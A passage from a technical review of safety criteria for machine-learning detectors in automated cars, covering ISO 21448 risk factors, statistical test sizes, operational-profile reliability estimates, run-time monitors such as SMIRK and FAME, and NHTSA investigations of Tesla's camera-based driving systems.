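- *h* is the probability that this behaviour injures someone.

The carmaker adds up the products for all conditions and compares the total with its acceptance criterion.

### Four factors and three properties

Putze and colleagues propose a similar sum to correct the formula in Annex C of ISO 21448:

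*P*(H) ≤ Σ *P*(T) × *P*(B|T) × *P*(E|B,T) × *P*(H|E,B,T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The sum is an upper limit because it counts both paths when two paths to the same harm coincide. It covers only the paths analysts have identified. It also has no term for a learned model, so a carmaker has to split *P*(B|T), the probability that the condition leads to hazardous behaviour, into *e* and *b*.

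In the earlier braking example, the car passes a sign it could mistake for a vehicle every 10 km, one unwanted braking in 100 injures someone, and the limit is one injury per 10 million km. That leaves

*e* × *b* = (1/10,000,000) / (1/10 × 1/100) = 1/10,000

Suppose misread signs are allowed to make the car brake at most once per 10,000 signs. If one misread sign in 50 makes the car brake, the detector can misread at most one sign in 200. Engineers can test the detector against that limit, but the limit depends on the one-in-50 figure, which they can't find by testing the detector alone.

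Rare conditions can account for most of the total rate of harm. Suppose the car meets an unfamiliar type of sign only once in 10,000 km, but the detector misreads 80% of these signs, and half of the misreadings last long enough to make the car brake. The car then brakes unnecessarily once per 25,000 km and causes one injury per 2.5 million km, which is four times the limit for all conditions together.

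The three properties affect different factors.

| Factor | Unfamiliar inputs | Adversarial examples | Calibration | How a company could estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, the condition occurs | Unknown for things nobody has seen yet | Depends on what people decide to do | No effect | Road surveys and fleet data, for conditions on a list |
| *e*, the model errs | Often high | High if the attack works | No effect, since the answers stay the same | Tests on labelled images of the condition |
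| *b*, the car behaves dangerously | High if the error lasts for many frames | An attacker can try to make the error last | Main effect: a low score lets the car slow down | Tests of the detector together with the driving software |
| *h*, someone gets hurt | Little direct effect | An attacker can choose a dangerous place | Little direct effect | Traffic and accident data, checked for this car |

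*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) outlines a Mercedes-Benz project that would use recordings from customers' cars to estimate how often driving scenarios occur. Software would reduce each manoeuvre to a short equation, such as a polynomial for a vehicle's position over time, so that the car would have little data to transmit. The project has no results yet. Because it concentrates on how road users move, it could estimate how often another car follows too closely, which is part of *h*, but not how often a sign is faded or covered in snow.

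Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because the factors may rise together. Reichenbächer and colleagues cite a clause in ISO 21448 under which a company that argues from the rarity of a dangerous scenario must consider whether triggering conditions are more common in that scenario.

Suppose 10% of driving takes place in fog. The detector misreads 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 4% in fog. Unwanted braking injures someone 0.5% of the time in clear weather and 5.5% in fog, where the driver behind notices it late. Over all driving, the average misreading rate is 0.49% and the average injury rate is 1%. If every misread sign made the car brake, multiplying these averages would give 49 injuries per million signs. Calculating clear weather and fog separately gives about 225.

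The standard's vocabulary makes it harder to agree on the factors. Putze and colleagues found no formal definition of *occurrence*, ISO's word for the probability of meeting a triggering condition. *Exposure*, which is part of *h*, comes from ISO 26262, where it refers to a "failure mode", but a SOTIF hazard involves no failure. *Controllability* concerns how people react, even though an automated car might avoid the collision on its own. A *hazardous event* is either a moment in time or a combination of a hazard and a situation, depending on the standard. One team could therefore count hazardous events per hour while another measured the share of time the car spends in them, and both could claim to follow the standard.

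Putze and colleagues fix most of these problems with small changes to the definitions. Because the probabilities depend on the car, they also want the company to validate each one for its own system or justify using a value from elsewhere.

### Ten frames of the same sign

Hawkins derives his stop-sign requirement from a permitted number of missed signs. It limits *e* for each frame by requiring the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames. Suppose the car has ten frames of a sign and needs to detect it in only one. The table shows three invented detectors that all meet the requirement exactly.

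| Which frames the detector misses | Share of frames missed | Signs missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| A random frame in twenty | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Every frame of one sign in 100, and about 4% of the other frames at random | 5% | 1 in 100 |
| Every frame of one sign in twenty, and no others | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The figure for random misses, 0.05¹⁰, is correct only if the frames are independent, and they rarely are. In the middle row, the result depends almost entirely on the one sign in 100 that the detector misses in every frame, so the number of frames hardly matters.

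To judge these detectors, the carmaker needs a limit on how many whole signs the car may miss. Suppose the car meets a stop sign every 5 km, one missed sign in 100 leads to an injury, and the limit is again one injury per 10 million km. The car may then miss one stop sign in 20,000. The detector with random misses does far better than this limit requires, while the one that never detects one sign in twenty misses 1,000 times as many signs as the limit allows.

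Independence is just as important between sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one object in 100 and their errors are independent, they both miss the same object only once in 10,000. If the scanner also misses half of the objects that the camera misses, the car fails to detect one object in 200.

A better requirement sets the detection target per encounter instead of per frame. In his slides on safety assurance, Burton gives the example of a detector that has to find each pedestrian within critical range in any sequence of *N* images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. He doesn't specify *N* or the accuracy. The car's speed and braking distance would determine how many images the detector can miss a pedestrian in. At 30 frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 4.6 metres in the third of a second that ten images take.

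This changes the size of the test too. A recording of 1,000 approaches with 60 frames each provides at most 1,000 independent trials.

### Zero failures in *n* trials

The calculation behind the test distances in Annex C also works for separate trials. A company that sees no failures in *n* independent trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

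The rule quickly leads to very large tests. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of at most about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. For comparison, Putze and colleagues cite an aviation limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test needed without a failure |
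|---|---|
| The detector misreads at most one sign in 200 | About 600 signs |
| The car brakes needlessly at most once per 100,000 km | 300,000 km |
| The car misses at most one stop sign in 20,000 | 60,000 approaches |
| At most 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single vehicle |

The detector test is so small because the other factors also lower the estimated rate of harm, so the company has to establish those factors too. If it wants 95% confidence in a product of four estimates, it can conservatively establish each at 98.75% confidence, which increases the detector test from about 600 signs to about 875.

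Estimating *b* is hard when the detector is good. If it misreads none of the 875 signs, the company has no errors to trace through to the car's behaviour. The company would have to insert artificial errors into recorded or simulated drives and see when the car brakes, and the result would again depend on the pattern of errors. A false vehicle that appears in single frames at random may never cause braking, while one that persists for two seconds almost certainly will. A company that inserted only random errors could conclude that *b* is close to zero when it is not.

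Unknown inputs make the problem worse because the rule of three gives no limit on the error rate for a type of sign that never appeared in the test. The model might fail on every one. The company can only put an upper bound on how often such signs occur. Suppose the car makes 60,000 approaches, detects every sign, and meets only familiar types. By the same rule, unfamiliar types could still make up one approach in 20,000. If the detector misses them all, they use up the whole allowance for missed signs. The one-in-20,000 bound applies only as long as the mix of signs on the roads stays the same.

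Burton and Herd describe this as a gap between the estimated failure rate and the rate in use. They would accept a model if it is likely enough to meet its safety requirement when each input is weighted by how often it occurs in the operational design domain. Nobody knows those weights exactly, so testers take a finite sample and usually count every image equally. In the fog example, a test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy images would give an error rate of about 2%, but the rate on the road is 0.49%. Overestimating the rate is the safer mistake, but a test set with too little fog would underestimate it.

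### Weighting robustness by use

A group led from the University of Liverpool tried to include these weights in the calculation. Their method combines an *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, with tests of how the model handles small changes to those inputs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presented the method, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended it to larger images and robots.

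The result is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input:

*λ* = Σ *Opᵢ* × *λᵢ*

The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. *Opᵢ* is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λᵢ* is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between recorded inputs with different labels, and make the cells small enough that each should contain only one correct label.
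2. Estimate *Opᵢ* from recorded data by spreading each data point out into a small hill and adding up the hills.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model misclassifies.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the products.

A robustness proof, by contrast, shows that a ball around an image contains no harmful change. A single harmful point in a large cell adds almost nothing to *λ*, because ordinary use is unlikely to produce it. Giving that point so little weight is reasonable for accidental changes but not for attacks, since an attacker would look for exactly that point.

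The same idea can guide testing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that rarely occur, and should look for those that are relatively likely to appear in use.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on simple data, where each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. One dataset came from a challenge by the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which the points could stand for red and green lights. The table compares the ordinary test error with the average over all cells and with the weighted result *λ*.

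| Data | Test error | Average error, all cells counted equally | Average weighted by use (*λ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The weights matter most for the Siemens data, because the model makes its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes and many inputs fall there. In the first two rows, *λ* is much lower than the test error. Dong and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the models are robust, but robustness doesn't fully explain the gap. The method assumes that its data represent actual use, and if the test data do too, the test error estimates the same probability as *λ*.

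A likelier explanation is how the method treats empty cells. The Siemens grid has 62,500 cells, and a cell without recorded data has no known label. The method gives it the label that the model chooses most often there, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts no errors. Dong and colleagues assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, but this assumption is least safe for unfamiliar inputs, where cells are also most likely to be empty.

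The stated confidence limits don't allow for this. For the Siemens data, the 97.5% upper limit on *λ* is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate and far below the test error. That figure follows from the paper's formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the values are variances, the limit should be about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

The method rests on seven stated assumptions:

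- The distance between classes exists, and the data are good enough to estimate it.
- The recorded data represent actual use.
- Every input in a sufficiently small cell has the same correct label.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for the cells are independent of each other.
- For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells.

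Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about recorded data may fail, because developers usually balance their training data across classes. A dataset with equal numbers of stop signs and speed limit signs would give the wrong weights for most roads. The definition of *λ* also treats successive inputs as independent, even though ten frames may show the same sign, as discussed earlier. Any of the three detectors in the earlier table could have a *λ* of 5%.

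A grid is impossible for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Dong and colleagues instead train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test a random sample of balls around the images. For CIFAR-10, each ball has a radius of 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels, and takes 6.74 seconds to test. That is fast enough for a sample, but how well the compressed data describe real use also has to be checked.

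They also applied the method to a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training the detector against attacks reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The same kind of training had lowered *λ* on CIFAR-10, but the robot's results showed that it can make a detector less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much, so a carmaker that looked only at robustness would have chosen the wrong detector.

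Dong and colleagues use conventional safety analysis for the rest of the chain. Their example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. They examine each flow of data in the vehicle for possible deviations, such as a wrong or late value. For instance, a wrong object label can reach the obstacle-avoidance software and bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline. A *fault tree* combines such chains of events with the probabilities of other failures. Engineers can then work backwards from the tolerable probability of the final event to the reliability the classifier needs.

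This is a sound way to connect *e* with *b*, but the example has no number for the top-level tolerable probability. Dong and colleagues would base it on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they expect historical data on them to be scarce and urge the industry to start collecting it. Carmakers are better off because they have accident statistics.

### Doubt about the argument itself

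Even a complete chain of estimates can leave out important sources of uncertainty. Burton and Herd divide uncertainty into four levels, taken from Dow (2012). The lowest is random variation in the world, and the next is uncertainty about a measured probability. The upper two are doubts about whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands what produces the events. Confidence limits on a robustness score address the lower two levels. They don't show that robustness is the right thing to measure or that the test images resemble conditions on the road.

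Burton and Herd apply this to an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that supports pedestrian recognition, and find three separate doubts:

- Engineers can't define an unfamiliar input precisely, because they have no complete description of what pedestrians look like.
- They can't easily measure how well the OOD detector works, because unfamiliar inputs are rare.
- They may not know how much unfamiliar inputs contribute to the overall failure rate.

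The last of these casts doubt on the chain itself, since even a perfect OOD detector would prevent few accidents if most involve familiar pedestrians. Burton and Herd recommend experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they cause wrong outputs, which would provide estimates of *f* and *e*. They also suggest simplifying the task, for example by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian.

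Burton and Herd think a convincing safety argument may be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the model is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. They consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods if the environment, task and model are all highly uncertain, as seems to be the case for a neural network that detects pedestrians in city traffic. They would start with a more restricted setting and relax the restrictions as evidence from use accumulates. A restricted setting also simplifies the calculation because there are fewer conditions to add up.

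*What's Really Different with AI?* attributes part of the difficulty to turning a safety target for the whole car into pass-or-fail criteria for its parts, which is hard whether or not those parts use machine learning. The paper endorses a call by Troubitsyna and colleagues (2024) for research that relates the performance metrics of AI models to the safety metrics of the whole system. It proposes deriving the requirements for the model from the behaviour expected of the car.

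Its worked example is a car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between them. The analysis starts from the goal of avoiding collisions with pedestrians, shows that the specification didn't mention hidden areas, and ends with a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. This is a clear method for getting from a hazard to a data requirement, and engineers could use it for many other scenarios. But the example deliberately leaves out numbers, so it doesn't specify how many hidden areas the data must contain or how often the model may fail to allow for one.

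### Whether vehicle tests are enough

A carmaker might respond that it doesn't need a separate criterion for the detector. A detector error can hurt someone only through the car's behaviour, so the carmaker could test the car and let its developers use whatever scores they like. This argument has considerable merit, because a vehicle test includes the real pattern of errors across frames, and it includes *b*, so nobody has to estimate it. It also protects against misleading component scores, such as a high robustness figure for a detector that reads signs badly.

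Whether a vehicle test is practical depends on how rare the dangerous behaviour has to be. Suppose the carmaker has 100 test cars that each drive 300 km a day. They would cover the 300,000 km needed for unwanted braking in ten days, which is practical. But that distance depends on an estimate of *h*, the one injury per 100 cases of unwanted braking. Demonstrating the injury limit directly would take 30 million km, or 1,000 days. The 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would take the same cars about 40 years.

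Retraining makes this harder. A new version of the detector can fail in places where the old one worked, so kilometres driven with the old version don't automatically count for the new one. A carmaker that updates its detector four times a year has about 90 days for each version, which is enough time to repeat the braking test but not the 1,000-day one. With a separate test for the detector, it could check each version on the same 875 signs in an afternoon, but developers might then tune the model to those signs.

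Separate estimates also help when confusing signs become more or less common. If the car moves to a region where it passes one every 2 km instead of every 10 km, it must brake for no more than one such sign in 50,000. A carmaker that has measured *e* and *b* can check whether it meets this limit without another vehicle test, provided the signs are of the same kind.

The detector test can't replace the vehicle test either, because a change in the driving software can alter *b* while the detector stays the same. If the new software brakes after three frames instead of ten, an error that used to be harmless may become dangerous. The carmaker would then have to measure *b* again and might have to tighten the limit on misread signs.

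Neither test provides *f* for an adversarial patch. Both give a rate per attack, which the carmaker can't add to a rate of injuries per kilometre.

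## Monitors in the running vehicle and evidence from the road

If retraining can't bring a detector's errors below the limit, a carmaker can add a run-time monitor, which checks the model's inputs or outputs while the car is driving and triggers a safe response if it detects a problem. The detector still makes the same errors, but the monitor lowers *b*, the probability that an error makes the car behave dangerously. Adding a monitor is one of the design changes engineers can make under Clause 8 of ISO 21448.

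### From an alarm to a safe state

A monitor only helps if everything after the alarm works too:

1. The monitor checks an image, or the detector's output for that image.
2. It raises an alarm if the result crosses a threshold.
3. The driving software decides whether to act at once or wait for more alarms.
4. The car starts a fallback.
5. The car reaches a safe state, for example at a standstill or under the driver's control.

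*Taming Silent Failures* describes three kinds of fallback. The car can make a controlled stop, switch to a backup such as a simpler controller without AI, or carry on with reduced performance, for example by slowing down and asking the driver to take over.

These steps take time. If a car travelling at speed *v* would reach a stationary obstacle in *T* seconds and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, it must start braking within

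*T* − *v* / (2*a*)

A car travelling at 70 km/h, 4 seconds from an obstacle, must start braking within 2.8 seconds to stop in time, assuming hard braking at 8 m/s². A monitor that waits for five frames at ten frames a second uses half a second of that, which is fine if the car brakes by itself. If the car relies on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, the total is 3 seconds and the car hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h.

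The fallback can also hurt people. Let *R* be the rate of injuries without the monitor, *d* the share of them that the monitor and fallback prevent, *A* the number of alarms per kilometre, and *g* the probability that a fallback injures someone. The new rate is

*R*′ = (1 − *d*) × *R* + *A* × *g*

The monitor makes the car safer only if *A* × *g* is smaller than *d* × *R*. In the earlier example, unfamiliar signs caused one injury per 2.5 million km. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of these injuries. If its fallback is hard braking, which injures someone once in every 100 uses, the monitor must raise fewer than one alarm per 28,000 km or it does more harm than good. If the car only slows gently, and this injures someone once in every 10,000 uses, the limit is one alarm per 280 km. A mild fallback therefore makes a mediocre monitor much more useful, provided the fallback still prevents the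 injuries.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* works through a complete example and makes the code, data and safety case public. Swedish researchers and companies built SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, for a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They deliberately limited its ODD to driving at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

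The team used the SOTIF process to find hazards and write the system's requirements, and AMLAS to build the safety case for the learned component. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It requires 34 pieces of evidence, from data requirements to a log of known errors. The team excluded attacks because ISO 21448 excludes them.

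The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

When the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, SMIRK uses a YOLOv5 detector to look for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the detector finds one, SMIRK passes that part of the image to an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct images like its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. If the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake. A further check applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the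 ground.

SMIRK's fallback is therefore to keep driving. The monitor can prevent ghost braking, but it can't help with a pedestrian the detector has missed, and it can cause a miss by rejecting a real person.

Engineers outside the development team tested the model on pedestrians and shapes that the team had not used. The table gives their results for the main requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
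|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, as a share of all images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids and cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. The remaining 23 were all in pictures of pedestrians, where the detector's box overlapped the true one too little to count as correct, so braking for them would not have been ghost braking. But missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972.

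The team concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, one written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences have no more than one miss, and the test allowed 3% of sequences to have more. SMIRK fails the written limit with the monitor, and removing the monitor leaves the detector with too many false detections.

All 2,762 additional misses happened within 50 metres, and about 92% of them were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 0.08% of his images, and adding the monitor raised this to 3.8%. The training data contained a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual, but no construction worker. The monitor was supposed to reject inputs that did not resemble the training data, and he differed from that data to some extent. Requiring a monitor to reject unfamiliar inputs can therefore conflict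 with protecting people who look different from those in the training data.

Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection could cancel braking for the entire approach. This did not happen in the simulated drives. The team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians to cover every pair of conditions, such as a running child and a fast car. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The construction worker appeared in only four scenarios, too few to show how a 3.8% miss rate per image would affect braking for him.

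SMIRK never braked for a shape in the 13 scenarios that contained one. Even if those were independent random trials, 13 successes would be compatible with a ghost braking rate of up to about 21%. The shapes are also much simpler than the animals and traffic cones that a real car would have to distinguish from people.

SMIRK comes closer to a measurable criterion for unfamiliar inputs than the stop-sign example in ISO/PAS 8800, because it specifies the test objects, the quantities and the limits. But it gives no reason why those limits keep the risk acceptable. The 93% limit comes from an example in AMLAS, and the team adapted most of the other limits from earlier research, not from accident rates. The team did not test calibration. It set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 to limit false detections, but did not check how often detections with that score are correct.

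### A rule for pedestrians within 30 metres

A monitor can also check whether the detector's output makes sense over time. *Taming Silent Failures*, by Guan-Yan Yang and Farn Wang of National Taiwan University, presents a method called FAME. Engineers write a safety rule in *signal temporal logic*, a mathematical language for describing how values change over time. A program then turns the rule into a small monitor that runs alongside the detector.

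Yang and Wang tested their own monitor in the CARLA driving simulator, on 100 ordinary drives and 100 made difficult by rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. An object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the YOLOv4 detector it checked.

The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult drives, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it was tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary drives.

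The 93.5% rate (29 out of 31) is less impressive than it sounds, because with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also counted a failure when the detector's output broke the rule, which is much the same thing that the monitor checks. In one of their examples, the confidence score for a pedestrian dropped to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered, which breaks the rule but might not affect how the car drives.

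Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% for the share of ordinary drives with a false alarm. If each drive were a kilometre long, this would allow one false alarm every 28 km, ten times as many as the earlier example permits even when the vehicle only slows gently. Confirming the earlier example's rate would take about 830 such drives without a false alarm. The test stopped at the alarm, and they report no fallback manoeuvres, delay or comparison with the time to collision, so their results provide only part of *d* and no information about *g*.

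In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang suggest another rule, that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". Testers could check this in a simulator, where they know which pedestrians are real. A car on the road would need a second source of information, such as radar or the object's movement. FAME depends on confidence scores, so it is weakest when the detector is confidently wrong.

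### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a monitor already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

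NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the preliminary stage of the investigation, which covered about 2.4 million cars. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

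In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine the updated system and six more incidents that might be related. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still active and put the number of cars at about 3.2 million. The documents show a pattern that worries the regulator, but they don't establish that the cars have a defect or that an earlier warning would have prevented the crashes.

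The property most clearly involved is how the system handles changed inputs. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so SOTIF analysts would place them among the known hazards. Calibration may also have played a part, if the detector's confidence stayed high as its view got worse, but the documents don't show whether this happened.

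Some of what NHTSA asked Tesla to provide in July 2026 could serve as the basis of a release test:

- How long does the system take to recognise an obscured view after it first appears?
- How much time passes before it alerts the driver, and before it disengages?
- Which conditions can it not recognise at all?
- How far can it detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare?

NHTSA also asked for the monthly distance driven in each mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer some of the other questions, including the one about each crash's details. Answers to the questions above were still due on 12 August.

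A pre-release criterion could have caught late warnings in conditions that testers knew to stage. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 118 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least 4.2 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle. The system can't time a warning by an obstacle it hasn't detected, so it would have to alert the driver whenever it could no longer detect a vehicle 118 metres ahead. Testers could measure how often it does so in fog, dust and low sun, and how often it warns drivers needlessly in clear weather.

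Such a test would still assume an attentive driver. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California and seriously injured two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that FSD was on. If his account is right, a warning 4.2 seconds before impact could have helped only if it woke him.

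### Unwanted braking and school zones

NHTSA also investigated Tesla vehicles that braked unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that it closed the investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This is some evidence that drivers usually cope with unwanted braking better than SMIRK's hazard analysis suggests. But SMIRK always brakes with full force, while NHTSA investigated unexpected deceleration, which may be much milder. NHTSA's stated reason doesn't address the cause of the braking, so it doesn't link the braking to any of the three properties. Testing against a limit on unwanted braking per kilometre could have revealed the problem before release, and the company would then have had to decide how much braking was acceptable.

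A case involving driverless taxis is at a much earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opens a review of a petition about Tesla's fleet of roughly 1,000 Robotaxis. The petitioner alleges that the cars exceed school-zone speed limits while those limits are in force, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA lists four incidents and no crashes. It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, so the document is evidence only that the allegation was made.

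Even if the allegation is true, the cause may be unrelated to the three properties. The detector could have misread an unfamiliar sign, but the map could also have lacked the zone, or the software could have used the wrong hours. A test of out-of-distribution inputs would catch only the misread sign. A vehicle test under Clause 10 could catch all three faults, because school zones are a known scenario and testers can easily compare the car's speed with the limit. The testers would have to include zones with different signs and test each zone when the lower limit applies and when it doesn't.

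### What happens after a surprise

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires the company to keep watching for such problems after release. If a car does something unexpected, engineers have to find the triggering condition, reassess the risk and decide whether to change the system. They can also add the scenario to the tests for later versions.

Hodge and colleagues add that a car should log any breach of its safety requirements that would invalidate the safety case. They also call for an update strategy that sets out what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess its effects and how to correct the cause. FAME is designed to save the input, the wrong output and the broken rule each time it raises an alarm. Engineers can use these records to retrain the model, improve the rule or choose a better fallback.

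Tesla's Summon feature, which lets owners move their cars remotely, has a monitor for blocked cameras that improved after release. According to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*, Tesla released six software updates to improve detection, and further updates reduced missed blockages in wet and snowy conditions. NHTSA then closed its investigation, citing the small number of incidents and their low severity.

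Field monitoring finds unknown hazards only after people have been exposed to them, and a large fleet exposes more people before engineers can respond. Suppose an unknown weakness injures someone once per 100 million km. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 300 km a day would take about 11 months on average to produce the first injury. A fleet of 2.4 million cars that each drive 40 km a day would take about a day. But if engineers then need 30 days to correct the problem, the large fleet would injure about 29 more people in that time, while the small one would probably injure nobody. A company that expects unknown hazards therefore has good reason to start with a small fleet.

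The correction can take much longer than 30 days. The fatal Tesla crash in NHTSA's list happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to its degradation detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

A company can learn sooner if it records dangerous errors as well as injuries. If one error in 100 injures someone, the small fleet should have its first error after about three days, compared with about 11 months for its first injury. But the car has to detect the error, or someone has to find it in the recordings. A monitor that fails to detect glare logs no alarm, and a detector that classifies a pedestrian as a statue with high confidence leaves a record that looks normal, so the company may not learn of such errors until there is a crash.

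## Draft criteria for one detector, and the dispute over fixed thresholds

A carmaker is more likely to find such errors before a crash if it decides before release what its detector must achieve. The following criteria for a stop-sign detector are illustrative. No standard contains them, and most of their numbers are assumptions.

### One missed sign per 100,000 km

Hawkins doesn't say how many missed stop signs his example permits, so this illustration uses the earlier figures: a stop sign every 5 km, one injury per 100 missed signs, and a limit of one injury per 10 million km. The car may then miss at most one sign per 100,000 km, or one in 20,000.

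The car also has a run-time monitor. After an alarm, it treats the next junction as if it had a stop sign, and this slowing injures someone once in 10,000 uses. The company therefore has to divide the injury limit between missed signs and alarms, for example like this:

- Missed signs in familiar conditions get half the limit, which allows one miss in 40,000 approaches.
- Missed signs in unfamiliar conditions get a quarter. If one approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the car may miss the sign in one in 80 of those.
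- The response to alarms gets the remaining quarter, which allows one alarm per 4,000 km.

To show with 95% confidence that the car meets the limit for familiar conditions, the company needs about 120,000 approaches without a miss. With a stop sign every 5 km, that takes 600,000 km of driving, or 20 days for 100 test cars each driving 300 km a day.

### 840 approaches in conditions the developers haven't seen

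In unfamiliar conditions, the criterion should limit the share of silent misses, meaning approaches in which the detector misses the sign and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm in time for the car to stop. Hawkins mentions an image-processing step that might reject overly dark or noisy frames, which could trigger a safe state. These rejections have to count as alarms. Otherwise, a supplier could pass by rejecting every difficult image.

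The test needs conditions that the developers haven't seen, such as a stop sign half covered in snow, one held up by a road worker, or one with a new design. The National Academies want a separate verification team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. They add that if several teams independently write requirements that largely agree, this is an important sign that the requirements are valid. If only one team thinks of hand-held signs, the other teams' requirements have a gap.

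To show that the car silently misses at most one unfamiliar sign in 80, the team needs 239 independent approaches without a silent miss. Even a detector that misses only one sign in 200 would pass this test just 30% of the time. If the team instead plans 840 approaches and allows up to five misses, the evidence is equally strong and the same detector passes 75% of the time. The approaches also have to cover many different conditions.

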